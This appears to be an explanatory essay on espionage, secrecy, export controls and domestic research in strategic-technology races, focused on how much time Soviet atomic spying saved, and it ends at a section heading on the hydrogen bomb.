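# Espionage, Secrecy, Export Controls and Domestic Research in the Race for Strategic Technologies

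## What a state needs in order to acquire a strategic technology

A strategic technology is one that states expect to change their military or economic power relative to rivals. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. Others are jet aircraft, computers, semiconductors and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). The first state to acquire the technology is the leader, a state trying to acquire it after that is a follower, and the time between the leader's success and the follower's is the lead, or gap.

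States that lag behind in a strategic technology catch up by buying it, copying it, reinventing it or stealing it through espionage, and most programmes combine these methods. Leading states respond by keeping information secret and by imposing export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or know-how abroad.

Much of the evidence on how these measures work comes from the atomic bomb, which historians have studied closely. All five major powers of the Second World War tried to develop one, and Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that this makes it something like a natural experiment. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, and recorded a frequent objection to the comparison, that AI is a general-purpose technology while the bomb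 is a single weapon. A bomb needs fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a uranium bomb uses, and enrichment separates it from the chemically identical remainder. Plutonium is made in a nuclear reactor. The American wartime programme, the Manhattan Project, produced both materials and designed its weapons at a laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico.

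### The requirements

A follower has to decide to pursue the technology, and most states never do. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although about two dozen keep some capacity to build them. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine *Asterisk*, attributes the small number mainly to governments that weighed the costs and benefits and decided against building them. Forecasters had expected more nuclear states, and President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. A state that decides to try also has to fund the effort. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before it made a major political commitment, and about $1.8 billion in the three years after.

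The follower must also know that the technology is possible. The leader had to find this out at its own risk, but anyone who starts later can take it for granted, as Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. After 1945 some scientists argued that this had been the only real secret and that Hiroshima had revealed it. The historian Alex Wellerstein, replying to readers of his essay *Why spy?* (2015), explains why the better-informed American generals disagreed. They expected that a rival would need much time and effort to reinvent the industrial know-how, and they wanted secrecy to make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build, though they did not think it could prevent one for ever.

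A state also needs written designs and data, such as blueprints, measurements, computer code and operating instructions. Because these can be put into words or symbols, they are easy to copy and pass on. Iraqi engineers working on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, had help from specifications in a 1960 report by the engineer Gernot Zippe, according to *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007).

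Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn by doing. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes it as embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the concept, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers on it, yet builders elsewhere often failed until they hired someone who had worked on one at Berkeley.

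Even a very small gap of this kind can stop the work. Iranian technicians had the parts and plenty of information for their centrifuges, but a significant number of the machines broke apart. According to Carrigan, the engineers eventually found that the assemblers had not worn fabric gloves, and traces of sweat and skin had unbalanced the rotors. They lost a number of machines, and probably weeks, before finding this out. Other skills take much longer to acquire. Dennis reports that an American weapons laboratory needs roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative bomb designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such people at the height of the Cold War. He calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" because a programme without it fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but can still succeed.

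Tacit knowledge can eventually be built into machines. PCR, the standard laboratory method for copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine to do it. When this happens, a follower needs to obtain equipment rather than find skilled people, and export controls can restrict that equipment.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on materials and equipment. Separating uranium-235 took about 60 per cent of the budget, by Ord's account. Robichaud therefore treats highly enriched uranium and plutonium as the choke point, where restrictions have most effect. Raw ore was a less effective choke point. The United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, but low-grade ore is too plentiful for anyone to control for long.

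Finally, a state must be able to build the plants. The largest American enrichment process, gaseous diffusion, forced uranium gas through fine barriers. Building the plant accounted for 89 per cent of the cost of the process, and running it for the rest. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used more than five million barriers. According to the military-affairs site War on the Rocks, a Union Carbide executive told a committee that without American knowledge the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to build such a plant, and five for the barrier alone.

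Espionage, secrecy and export controls do not bear equally on these requirements.

| What the follower needs | Espionage by the follower | Secrecy by the leader | Export controls by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision to try | Can prompt it, by revealing a rival's programme | Can postpone it, while the rival remains unaware | Can discourage it, by raising the expected cost |
| Knowledge that it is possible | Can supply it early | Protects it until the first public use | Almost no effect |
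| Written designs and data | Strong effect: files and drawings are easy to copy | Strong effect: this is its main object | Some effect on legal transfers; none on theft |
| Tacit knowledge | Weak effect, unless skilled people move too | Some effect: keeps outsiders out of the laboratory | Some effect: can forbid training and technical help |
| Materials and equipment | Some effect: can find suppliers and arrange smuggling | Weak effect: can hide which items matter | Strong effect: this is their main object |
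| An industry to produce them | Weak effect: can show which processes work | Weak effect | Some effect: can withhold machine tools and components |

Most of what the table's strong effects leave out comes from people. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. Instead, they sent their own scientists abroad to train, often under civilian energy programmes, and brought them home. Guarded archives and customs inspections would not have caught the five heads of South African laboratories who trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

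### Absorptive capacity

Two followers can receive the same stolen file and get very different value from it. This difference is usually attributed to absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows in related fields. In one experiment they cite, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew another language, Pascal.

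A firm's own research therefore produces new knowledge and keeps the firm able to use knowledge produced by others. Research matters most for this second purpose when outside knowledge is complex or poorly suited to the firm's needs. It adds nothing when anyone could pick up the knowledge without special expertise. A firm cannot acquire this capacity simply by hiring, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns its own routines and equipment, and new technical staff take considerable time to become useful. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may suffer what Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. It no longer understands the signals that should change its mind, and returning to the field becomes more expensive each year.

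Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms and mentioned Japan only in passing as a national example, but their central idea largely applies to states too. One difference is that a firm that has fallen behind may sensibly leave the field, while a government that considers the technology vital may pay whatever it costs to re-enter. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, spoke of eating grass or leaves. Dennis observes that American physicists of the 1930s had very often grown up with amateur radio. They therefore arrived in the laboratory already able to solder, diagnose faulty vacuum tubes and read a circuit diagram, although no government had planned this as preparation for a weapons programme.

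Even a rich and scientifically strong country can fail to recognize the value of foreign research. Britain's MAUD Committee, which studied whether a uranium bomb was feasible, sent its report to the United States while the American effort was still small. Lyman Briggs, who headed that effort, was what Cohen and Levinthal call a gatekeeper, the person who receives outside information and translates it for colleagues. He filed away the report, the most valuable foreign document in the field, without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly over to find out why nobody had answered, and Ord credits his visit with helping to prompt the major American commitment.

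A separate question is whether stolen technology lets a follower do less research of its own or requires it to do more. Economists were later able to test this using the case of East Germany's industrial espionage.

### The bottleneck

How much sooner a follower finishes depends on which task the outside help shortens. The following model is an illustration only, with invented numbers. Suppose that a project consists of designing a device, producing the material for it and assembling the two, and that design and production run side by side. Then:

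finishing date = start + max(design time, material time) + assembly time

The term "max" means the larger of the two. The slowest necessary task, here the longer of design and production, is the bottleneck.

Suppose the follower needs 3 years for design, 4 for material and half a year for assembly, and works on design and material at the same time. It finishes after 4.5 years. If spies deliver documents that halve the design time to 1.5 years, it still finishes after 4.5 years, because the finished design has to wait for the material. If design takes 5 years instead, the follower finishes after 5.5 years without help. Halving the design time to 2.5 years then shortens the project by only one year, to 4.5 years, because material becomes the bottleneck.

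Suppose export controls lengthen material time from 4 years to 5. The follower with the three-year design loses a year, while the follower with the five-year design loses nothing unless its spies have already halved the design work. In that case, the controls cancel the year that the spies had saved. The effects of espionage and export controls therefore depend on each other and on how good the follower's designers already were.

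Operations researchers have built much larger versions. Skroch (2004), in *How to optimally interdict a belligerent project to develop a nuclear weapon*, modelled the development of a first nuclear weapon as a project in which some milestones can be reached by alternative paths, and showed how speeding up the critical tasks speeds up the whole project. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, modelled a contest between a state that wants its first weapons as quickly as possible and an opponent that wants to delay it.

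Real tasks are less separate than the formula assumes. Reactors helped physicists understand uranium well enough to design the uranium bomb. Scientists at Los Alamos first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun, but learned that this would not work and had to invent implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Staff can also move between tasks. If the spies' documents free physicists to help at the enrichment plant, even the first follower gains some time.

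The people in charge may be wrong about where the bottleneck lies. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that, early in the Manhattan Project, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

### Time, money and uncertainty

Help may save a lot of money even when it saves no time. In the first worked case, the follower finishes on the same day as it would without help but pays for half as much design work.

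Information about a rival's program can also reduce uncertainty about which methods work. Nobody knew in advance which enrichment method would work, so the United States paid for several, and for the plutonium route as well. It finished its first uranium bomb and its first plutonium bomb within three days of each other, although the uranium process cost about three times as much and yielded fewer bombs. A state that learns which routes succeeded can drop the rest, even if its spies obtain no technical drawings. This mostly saves money for a state that could have pursued every route, but it may save years for one that could afford only one. For example, if a state picks at random between two enrichment methods, one of which fails after two years of work, knowing which to choose saves it one year on average, provided that fissile material is the bottleneck.

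News of a failure can also mislead. The American, British and Soviet wartime programmes all gave up on centrifuges. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made them work with fairly minor changes, and they proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A spy who had accurately reported the wartime decision would have steered his own side away from the best method.

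### Measuring the time saved

Time saved is the difference between the date a follower succeeded and the date it would have succeeded without the help in question. Historians can look up the first date but have to estimate the second, so the result depends mostly on that estimate.

Forecasts made before the first Soviet atomic test are weak evidence of how much time espionage saved. Physicists who assessed Soviet talent, technology and access to uranium expected a bomb around 1951, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. American intelligence thought 1953 most probable, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted 20 years, largely because he doubted that Soviet industry could support the work (War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* compares the predictions). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Depending on the forecast used as the baseline, espionage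 would have saved two years, four years or more than fifteen. But the forecasters misjudged Soviet industry as well as Soviet spying, and this calculation attributes the effect of both errors to espionage. The Federation of American Scientists reports that some estimates put the saving at about two years.

Looking closely inside the Soviet programme helps, but how much espionage saved is still difficult to measure. Wellerstein considers it hard to quantify because Soviet scientists did not entirely trust what the spies sent and redid all the work independently. A result they checked may still have spared them a mistake, but the archives do not record mistakes that were avoided. A follower without spies might also have run its programme differently, by putting more people on the design or starting on it earlier.

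The delay that secrecy and export controls impose is just as hard to measure, for the same reason. Studies of this delay also can't include governments that considered the cost, time and risk and never started a programme, because they have no finishing date to compare. According to Robichaud, most governments fall into this group for nuclear weapons.

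## How much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Its designers had copied the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, using a description that a spy at Los Alamos supplied in June 1945. Since Russian archives began to open in the 1990s, this has become perhaps the best-documented theft of a strategic technology, but estimates of the time it saved still range from at most one year to about three.

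### What the spies passed on

The first important document was the report of Britain's MAUD Committee, which concluded in July 1941 that about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. The report reached Moscow that October. The source was almost certainly Moscow's British agent John Cairncross, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of *Stalin and the Bomb*, David Holloway's history of the Soviet project.

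Much more intelligence came from inside the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944, explained implosion to the Soviets and gave them a sketch of the plutonium bomb with its components and important dimensions. He also reported that plutonium nuclei often split spontaneously, which makes a gun-type plutonium bomb unworkable. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway says that this was completely new to the Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to measure.

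Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, independently sent a description of implosion and information on separating uranium-235. David Greenglass, a technician there, handed over part of the bomb's triggering mechanism. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, passed on 162 micrograms of uranium-235 and data about the Canadian reactor. Russell McNutt supplied plant designs from Oak Ridge. The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev put the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material.

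Money was not the spies' main motive. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Fuchs refused an offer of $1,500, and May said he had accepted about $200 against his will. Greenglass reasoned that if both great powers had the bomb, they would offset each other. Officials in Moscow suspected disinformation, so it helped that several people had volunteered separately. Two descriptions of implosion from different sources were much harder to dismiss than one.

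### How Kurchatov used the intelligence

The Soviet government did nothing with the MAUD report for almost a year. German armies were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the information from London might be a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project on 28 September 1942, after news of German work on the bomb had reached him through another channel. The physicist Igor Kurchatov, who became the project's scientific head, read the MAUD report that autumn and told his superiors that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had believed.

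Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Instead, he proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in meetings and seminars, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), and the physicists then did the research themselves. Many of them assumed that another secret group was working on the same problem, and Kurchatov gained a great reputation for scientific intuition. He was frank with the official he reported to, writing that espionage had allowed the project "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

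His colleagues could follow these hints because they had worked on closely related problems before the war. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that about 10 kilograms of fissile material would be enough for an explosive chain reaction. They started from an openly published paper by Rudolf Peierls, which also led to the British estimate of a bomb's size. Khariton later ran the Soviet weapons laboratory. His team checked everything in Fuchs's description, so espionage saved only the extra time they would have needed to work out the design themselves rather than check it.

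The intelligence had little effect on the size of the project before Hiroshima. In early 1945 the project employed perhaps 1,000 people, and in May Kurchatov and Beria asked for about 400 more for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin and Beria were by then well informed about the Manhattan Project, but Beria still suspected a trick to lure the Soviet Union into wasting resources. After nearly four years of good reports, it took the bombing of Hiroshima to persuade Stalin to approve a crash programme, which he did two weeks later, on 20 August 1945.

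### Poor ore and the plutonium bomb

General Groves tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands while the United States was still building its bomb. The United States already had rich ore from the Belgian Congo, and an Anglo-American agency, the Combined Development Trust, bought up other foreign sources. American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to pass to Soviet control. Groves also had the air force bomb a German plant that made uranium metal.

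This policy caused difficulty because in August 1945 the Soviet leadership did not know where its uranium would come from. Nobody had prospected for it systematically, the known deposits in Central Asia were undeveloped, and the Czechoslovak mine was too small. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) explains that Western analysts counted ore as high-grade if it contained at least 50 per cent uranium, whereas Soviet plants often had to work with 1 or 2 per cent.

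The Soviet Union responded with mass labour. Prospectors found large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge mountains of East Germany in 1946, and by 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people. About half of them were prospecting or mining, including 200,000 in Eastern Europe. Prisoners worked the mines in Central Asia. The ore purchases made Soviet uranium more expensive, led to more deaths and probably caused delays, but they could not stop a government willing to accept such losses.

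The stolen implosion design weakened the policy further, because it let the Soviet Union build a bomb without enriching uranium. A gun-type bomb needs highly enriched uranium, but an implosion bomb can use plutonium, which can be made in reactors that run on natural uranium. Chemists can separate the plutonium from the uranium fairly easily because they are different elements. Implosion also compresses the plutonium, so the bomb needs less of it.

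The historian Michael Gordin argues that the poor Soviet uranium ore was adequate for making plutonium, while separating enough uranium-235 would have been slower and more expensive. Plutonium's main advantage was that it avoided enrichment. It still required a great deal of uranium at the start, and the engineers who built the first production reactor loaded it with all the uranium then available in the country.

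A country can use plutonium in a bomb only if it knows how to make implosion work, and Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviet Union that knowledge. Western control of materials therefore depended on control of information, although different people ran the two efforts. If the Soviet designers had known only about the gun-type bomb, the shortage of good ore would have hurt them more.

### The task that set the finishing date

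How far espionage brought the test forward depends on which task was the bottleneck. Comparing the Soviet and American dates gives a good idea of which it was. The Soviet reactor dates come from Lobner, and the 1951 date for the first highly enriched uranium comes from Holloway.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experimental reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years |
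| First large plutonium reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | 3 years 8 months |
| First test of a plutonium bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium for a bomb | Mid-1945 | 1951 | About 6 years |

The Americans took 31 and a half months to get from their first reactor to their first bomb test, and the Soviets took 32. The Americans had to invent implosion in that time, while Khariton's team started with a description of it. If design had been the Soviet bottleneck, the Soviet interval should have been clearly shorter.

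Other evidence suggests that the supply of plutonium determined when the bomb was ready. Making plutonium required a reactor, and the reactor required uranium. In May 1945 Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov told Khariton that it had saved them a year on the experimental reactor. Some estimates credit all the espionage together with saving the same amount of time. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss the date. Plutonium production then ran into trouble. Holloway recalls that the first reactor had to close for a year, though this is hard to reconcile with the fourteen months between the start of the production reactor and the test.

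Khariton's laboratory, meanwhile, opened in the spring of 1946, more than three years before the test. Los Alamos had designed its bombs from scratch in a little over two years. On the simple model, then, the stolen design may have saved no time, because the laboratory could have finished its own design before the plutonium was ready.

Designing the plutonium bomb, however, depended on having plutonium to study. The Americans discovered the problem of spontaneous fission only in 1944, when they could measure plutonium from a reactor, and they then needed about a year to make implosion work. Without Fuchs, Soviet physicists would have had to wait for their own samples. If they had learned of the problem when their production reactor started in June 1948, and had then worked as fast as the Americans, they would have been ready by mid-1949 and espionage would have saved no time. If implosion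 had taken them two or three years, the test would have slipped to 1950 or 1951. By this rough calculation, espionage saved between zero and two years on design. The experimental reactor might have given them usable samples earlier, which would lower the estimate.

Spies also reported on reactors and plutonium production, where help would have sped up the step that was holding back the project. Kurchatov's remark about skipping labour-intensive phases suggests that some of this information was valuable, but nobody has worked out how many months it saved. Uranium enrichment is a reason for caution about how much such information helped, because the Soviet Union lagged furthest behind the United States in that area despite having Oak Ridge plant designs and reports on separation from both Fuchs and Hall.

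### The copied bomb and its successor

Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy the American bomb because they were under pressure to build one quickly. Copying a bomb that had already exploded was also much the safest choice, and they had personal reasons for caution. The scientists told a story that Beria had prepared a list of punishments, the worst of them execution, in case the test failed, and that he used the same list to award medals when it succeeded. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position.

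The copy yielded about 20 kilotons, equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested an improved bomb that weighed half as much and yielded about 40 kilotons, according to the military-history website Weapons and Warfare. Its core combined plutonium with uranium-235, which had become available by then.

Soviet physicists designed a better bomb than the one they had copied within about two years, so they probably would not have been stuck for long without Fuchs. This does not prove that they could have tested a bomb of their own in 1949, because by 1951 they had also learned a good deal from building the copy.

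### The estimates

Holloway's estimate is the most cited, and other writers report it as either one to two years or two to three. They differ largely because he gave a date, and they calculate the time saved from it in different ways. According to *Carnegie Quarterly*, he concluded that the best estimates were that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Subtracting 1949 from those years gives two to three years. Counting from the actual test in August 1949 to the beginning of each year gives about one and a half to two and a half, and counting to the end of 1952 gives more than three.

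His main argument was that Soviet scientists could use the intelligence because their own work was already advanced, and that they later developed the hydrogen bomb independently. In 2018 he said that without spies they would have gone ahead "more slowly", but he did not estimate the delay. The date of the first enriched uranium offers some independent support. A Soviet project that did not know about implosion might have fallen back on the gun-type bomb, which it could not have built before 1951.

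Other estimates are lower. *Weapons and Warfare* says Fuchs and Hall probably saved the project one to two years. A Russian account on the online archive Libmonster puts the gain from Fuchs's information at a year at most and attributes this view to many competent scientists. Neither source gives a basis for its figure.

Gordin suggests that espionage may have mainly reduced uncertainty rather than saved time. Stalin chose to imitate the American path closely because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable, and it looked more reliable still because two spies' reports agreed. Certainty was valuable to men who feared for their lives if the test failed, but it saved time only where the project would otherwise have tried something that did not work, such as a plutonium gun. The dates support Gordin's emphasis and make a saving of about one to two years more plausible than three.

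### The Russian argument over credit

Most of the Soviet scientists learned how much had come from spies only around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. Until then, they had regarded talk of Fuchs's spying as imperialist propaganda. Some had spent their careers believing they had solved these problems unaided, then learned that Khariton had known otherwise and not told them.

Scientists and the intelligence services then entered what Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), called a "bitter dispute". He thought that institutional pride was only part of it, and that Russians were also arguing about whether their country could make its own scientific discoveries or would always have to steal or borrow from the West.

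The scientists Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version* (1993), denied that intelligence rather than physics had produced the bomb, and pointed to Soviet physicists' research before 1941. Some intelligence veterans made very large claims about espionage. Pavel Sudoplatov, who had helped run atomic espionage, alleged that Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Niels Bohr had helped Soviet intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists investigated and found the charges wholly unsubstantiated.

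Each side had an interest in its own version, but Khariton's admission that the first bomb was a copy is stronger evidence because it went against his own interest. Both sides could also be largely right, since the design was American but the Soviet Union needed capable physicists to check it and a huge industry to produce the plutonium.

### What American forecasters expected

American officials disagreed about how long their monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen wartime research, told the secretary of war in September 1944 that a country with good technical and scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. Groves expected it to take 20. Several scientists and diplomats predicted in 1945 that the Soviet Union could test a bomb by 1949, the year of its first test.

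The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates produced the official forecasts, which became less accurate as the test approached. In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 it doubted that one was possible before 1953. By July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

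One of its calculations came within five months of the first Soviet test, in August 1949. In June 1947 the analysts thought that the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942. They assumed as a worst case that the remaining work would go at the American pace, which made January 1950 the earliest possible date. The Soviet reactor had actually been running since 25 December 1946. Had they known that, the same calculation would have given August 1949.

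The analysts did not take this worst case seriously because they trusted their uranium figures, which came from pre-war geological surveys and showed far too little ore for a large programme. They had good evidence to the contrary. In January 1947, an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, East Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts still decided that a project of this size was impossible, because they believed the ore for it did not exist.

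They also read later evidence through the same assumption. The July 1948 forecast, in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, mentions that the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947. This was probably true, since the project was about to miss Kurchatov's first deadline, but it was not behind the CIA's schedule. A 1949 estimate held by the National Security Archive notes signs of a completed plutonium extraction plant and suggests that the Soviets might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract. By then their production reactor had been running for about a year.

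Historians also disagree about the deeper cause. Vince Houghton, in *The Nuclear Spies*, blames the break-up of the centralised wartime system for atomic intelligence. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Book Review Roundtable*, find this unconvincing. McDonnell, one of the reviewers, points out that American agents learned the truth about the German project only after Allied armies overran its laboratories, which was not possible in the Soviet Union. Gallagher and Rovner put more weight on the exclusion of independent scientists from government after the war. Gallagher adds that belief in a slow Soviet project suited officials who opposed international control of atomic energy. Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, at first refused to accept that the Soviets had tested a bomb, even after American aircraft had collected radioactive particles from the test.

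The CIA's most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was almost four years too late, but much of that error came from underestimating the Soviet supply of uranium ore, which Fuchs and Hall had not increased.

### Whether the earlier bomb mattered in Korea

Even a saving of a year could have been important if it changed what Stalin was willing to do. North Korea invaded the South with his approval on 25 June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. Some historians of espionage have argued that he would not have taken the risk while the United States was the only nuclear power. If they are right, a saving of ten months was enough to make the war possible when it happened, and most of the estimates above are higher.

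A Soviet record of Stalin's talks with the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung in April 1950 provides some direct evidence for this. Stalin explained why an invasion had become possible. He mentioned the communist victory in China and the new Soviet alliance with Beijing, and said that the Americans seemed less inclined to intervene, partly because the Soviet Union now had the bomb.

The bomb was thus one consideration among several, and probably not the main one. American combat troops had left South Korea in mid-1949, and Stalin made his consent to the invasion depend on Mao's. He had also taken serious risks without a bomb, as when he blockaded Berlin in 1948. Holloway concludes that the test did not make Stalin feel secure, and the Soviet Union did not yet have a significant nuclear force. When Stalin refused Kim's request in March 1949, before the test, his main reasons were the weakness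 of the northern army and the presence of American troops in the South, rather than the American nuclear monopoly. If the Soviet bomb had come later, he might have refused again in 1950 or delayed the invasion by a year.

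## What rivals can learn or discover without spies

A leader can lose a secret even if nobody steals it. Its first success shows every rival that the technology is possible, its own government may publish part of the method, and competent scientists elsewhere can work out the rest. The Soviet hydrogen bomb is the best test of how far a rival can get this way. Soviet physicists did have stolen American documents on it, but these described a design that could not work.

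### Proof that it can be done

A government that doubts whether a weapon can work may never try to build it. Suppose a weapon is worth $2 billion to a government and would cost $1 billion to develop. The government should go ahead only if it puts the chance of success above one half. Once a rival has exploded such a weapon, the government knows that physics allows it and has to judge only whether its own engineers can build one.

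Proof that a technology is possible therefore mainly affects whether rivals try to build it. It usually reveals little about how to do so. Publications can reveal more, and the United States began publishing almost at once.

### The Smyth Report

The American government released an official account of the Manhattan Project within days of bombing Nagasaki. Henry DeWolf Smyth, who chaired Princeton's physics department, had started work on it in 1944. He later recalled that President Truman made the final decision to release it, on the advice of General Groves, Vannevar Bush and others. Smyth had meant to call it *Atomic Bombs*, but for secrecy the first printing carried only the cumbersome subtitle.

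Some officials supported publishing *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* because they believed that citizens of a democracy ought to know about something so important. Smyth wrote it for the engineers and scientists who could explain the subject to other citizens. Officials also expected the Soviet Union to find out most of the contents fairly easily. Groves wanted to use a single report to set the limits of open discussion and keep everything else secret, because journalists were investigating and tens of thousands of former employees were going home with things to tell.

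Smyth therefore concentrated on physics that scientists already knew or could easily deduce. He left out much of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, which had been harder than the physics, and he did not mention implosion. Fuchs and Hall had already described implosion to Moscow, so leaving it out protected less than Groves thought.

The Soviet authorities quickly had the report translated. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian version and noticed that the translators had compared the Army's first edition, of only about 1,000 copies, with the later Princeton edition and caught the differences. Such a comparison can show a rival which passages the censors regretted releasing. According to the historian Michael Gordin, Soviet engineers used the report as a general guide to separating isotopes and as a checklist of problems to solve. It also served as a primer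 for the thousands of people the government had drafted into the project.

A rival that steals a secret usually has to keep it secret too, so it can't use it to train a workforce. Kurchatov had to pass off what the spies sent him as his own intuition, whereas anyone in the Soviet project could read the Smyth Report. The report also showed how large the American effort had been and which methods had succeeded. It is hard to say how many months this saved, because the Soviet project's leaders already knew much of it.

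### A stolen design that could not work

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to start fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. In the 1940s, Edward Teller and his group at Los Alamos worked on a design that physicists now call the Classical Super. They hoped it would release the energy of at least 1,000 fission bombs. Fuchs attended the April 1946 conference that reviewed their work, and he left Los Alamos two months later.

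Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at the wartime laboratory, described the design's problems in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952). He explains that in 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated that the bomb would need far more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that has to be made in reactors, than Teller had assumed. That summer Ulam and Enrico Fermi found that the fusion would probably not spread through the fuel in any case. Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead that January. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) argue in *The H-Bomb* that the Americans could have done the crucial calculations before he decided, and Bethe agreed with them.

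The Soviet Union had the same design from Fuchs and called it the Tube. Much of what historians know about what happened to it comes from German Goncharov, a physicist who joined the Soviet weapons laboratory in the 1950s and later used Russian presidential archives that are closed to foreign scholars. Goncharov (1996), in *Thermonuclear Milestones*, found that the first Soviet document on the subject was a September 1945 memo from the physicist Yakov Frenkel to Kurchatov. Frenkel suggested using the heat of an atomic bomb to start fusion, and wrongly thought that lead could undergo fission. Intelligence reports on the American work began to arrive the same year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a Soviet agent asked Fuchs in 1947 about "the tritium bomb", and Fuchs was so surprised by the wording that he suspected Moscow had another source.

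In 1948 Fuchs handed over detailed documents on the hydrogen bomb, and in response the Soviet government ordered a check on whether such a bomb was feasible. Yakov Zeldovich's group had been working on a hydrogen bomb design called the Tube since 1946. The government now brought in a second group, under Igor Tamm, to help with the calculations. It included Andrei Sakharov, then 27.

Within two months Sakharov, who had not seen the American material, doubted the Tube and had invented a different bomb, the "layer cake". In March 1949 Khariton asked to show the American material to Tamm, but Beria refused, so as "not to attract unnecessary persons to these documents" (Gorelik, 2020, *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*). The layer cake somewhat resembled Teller's Alarm Clock, but Teller thought of that on 31 August 1946, after Fuchs had left Los Alamos. In the autumn of 1948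 Vitaly Ginzburg, in Tamm's group, also proposed a better fusion fuel, which the Americans thought of only about two years later. These are good examples of competent people finding the same thing separately.

Even so, Soviet leaders did not order a hydrogen bomb to be built until Truman had announced the American programme on 31 January 1950. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, shows that recommendations had been ready since the middle of 1949 but officials had not acted on them. The Soviet committee in charge of the bomb discussed the announcement within four days, and on 26 February the government ordered work on both the layer cake and the Tube. Both countries therefore began crash programmes within a month of each other, while still relying partly on a design that did not work.

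### The layer cake and the idea of 1954

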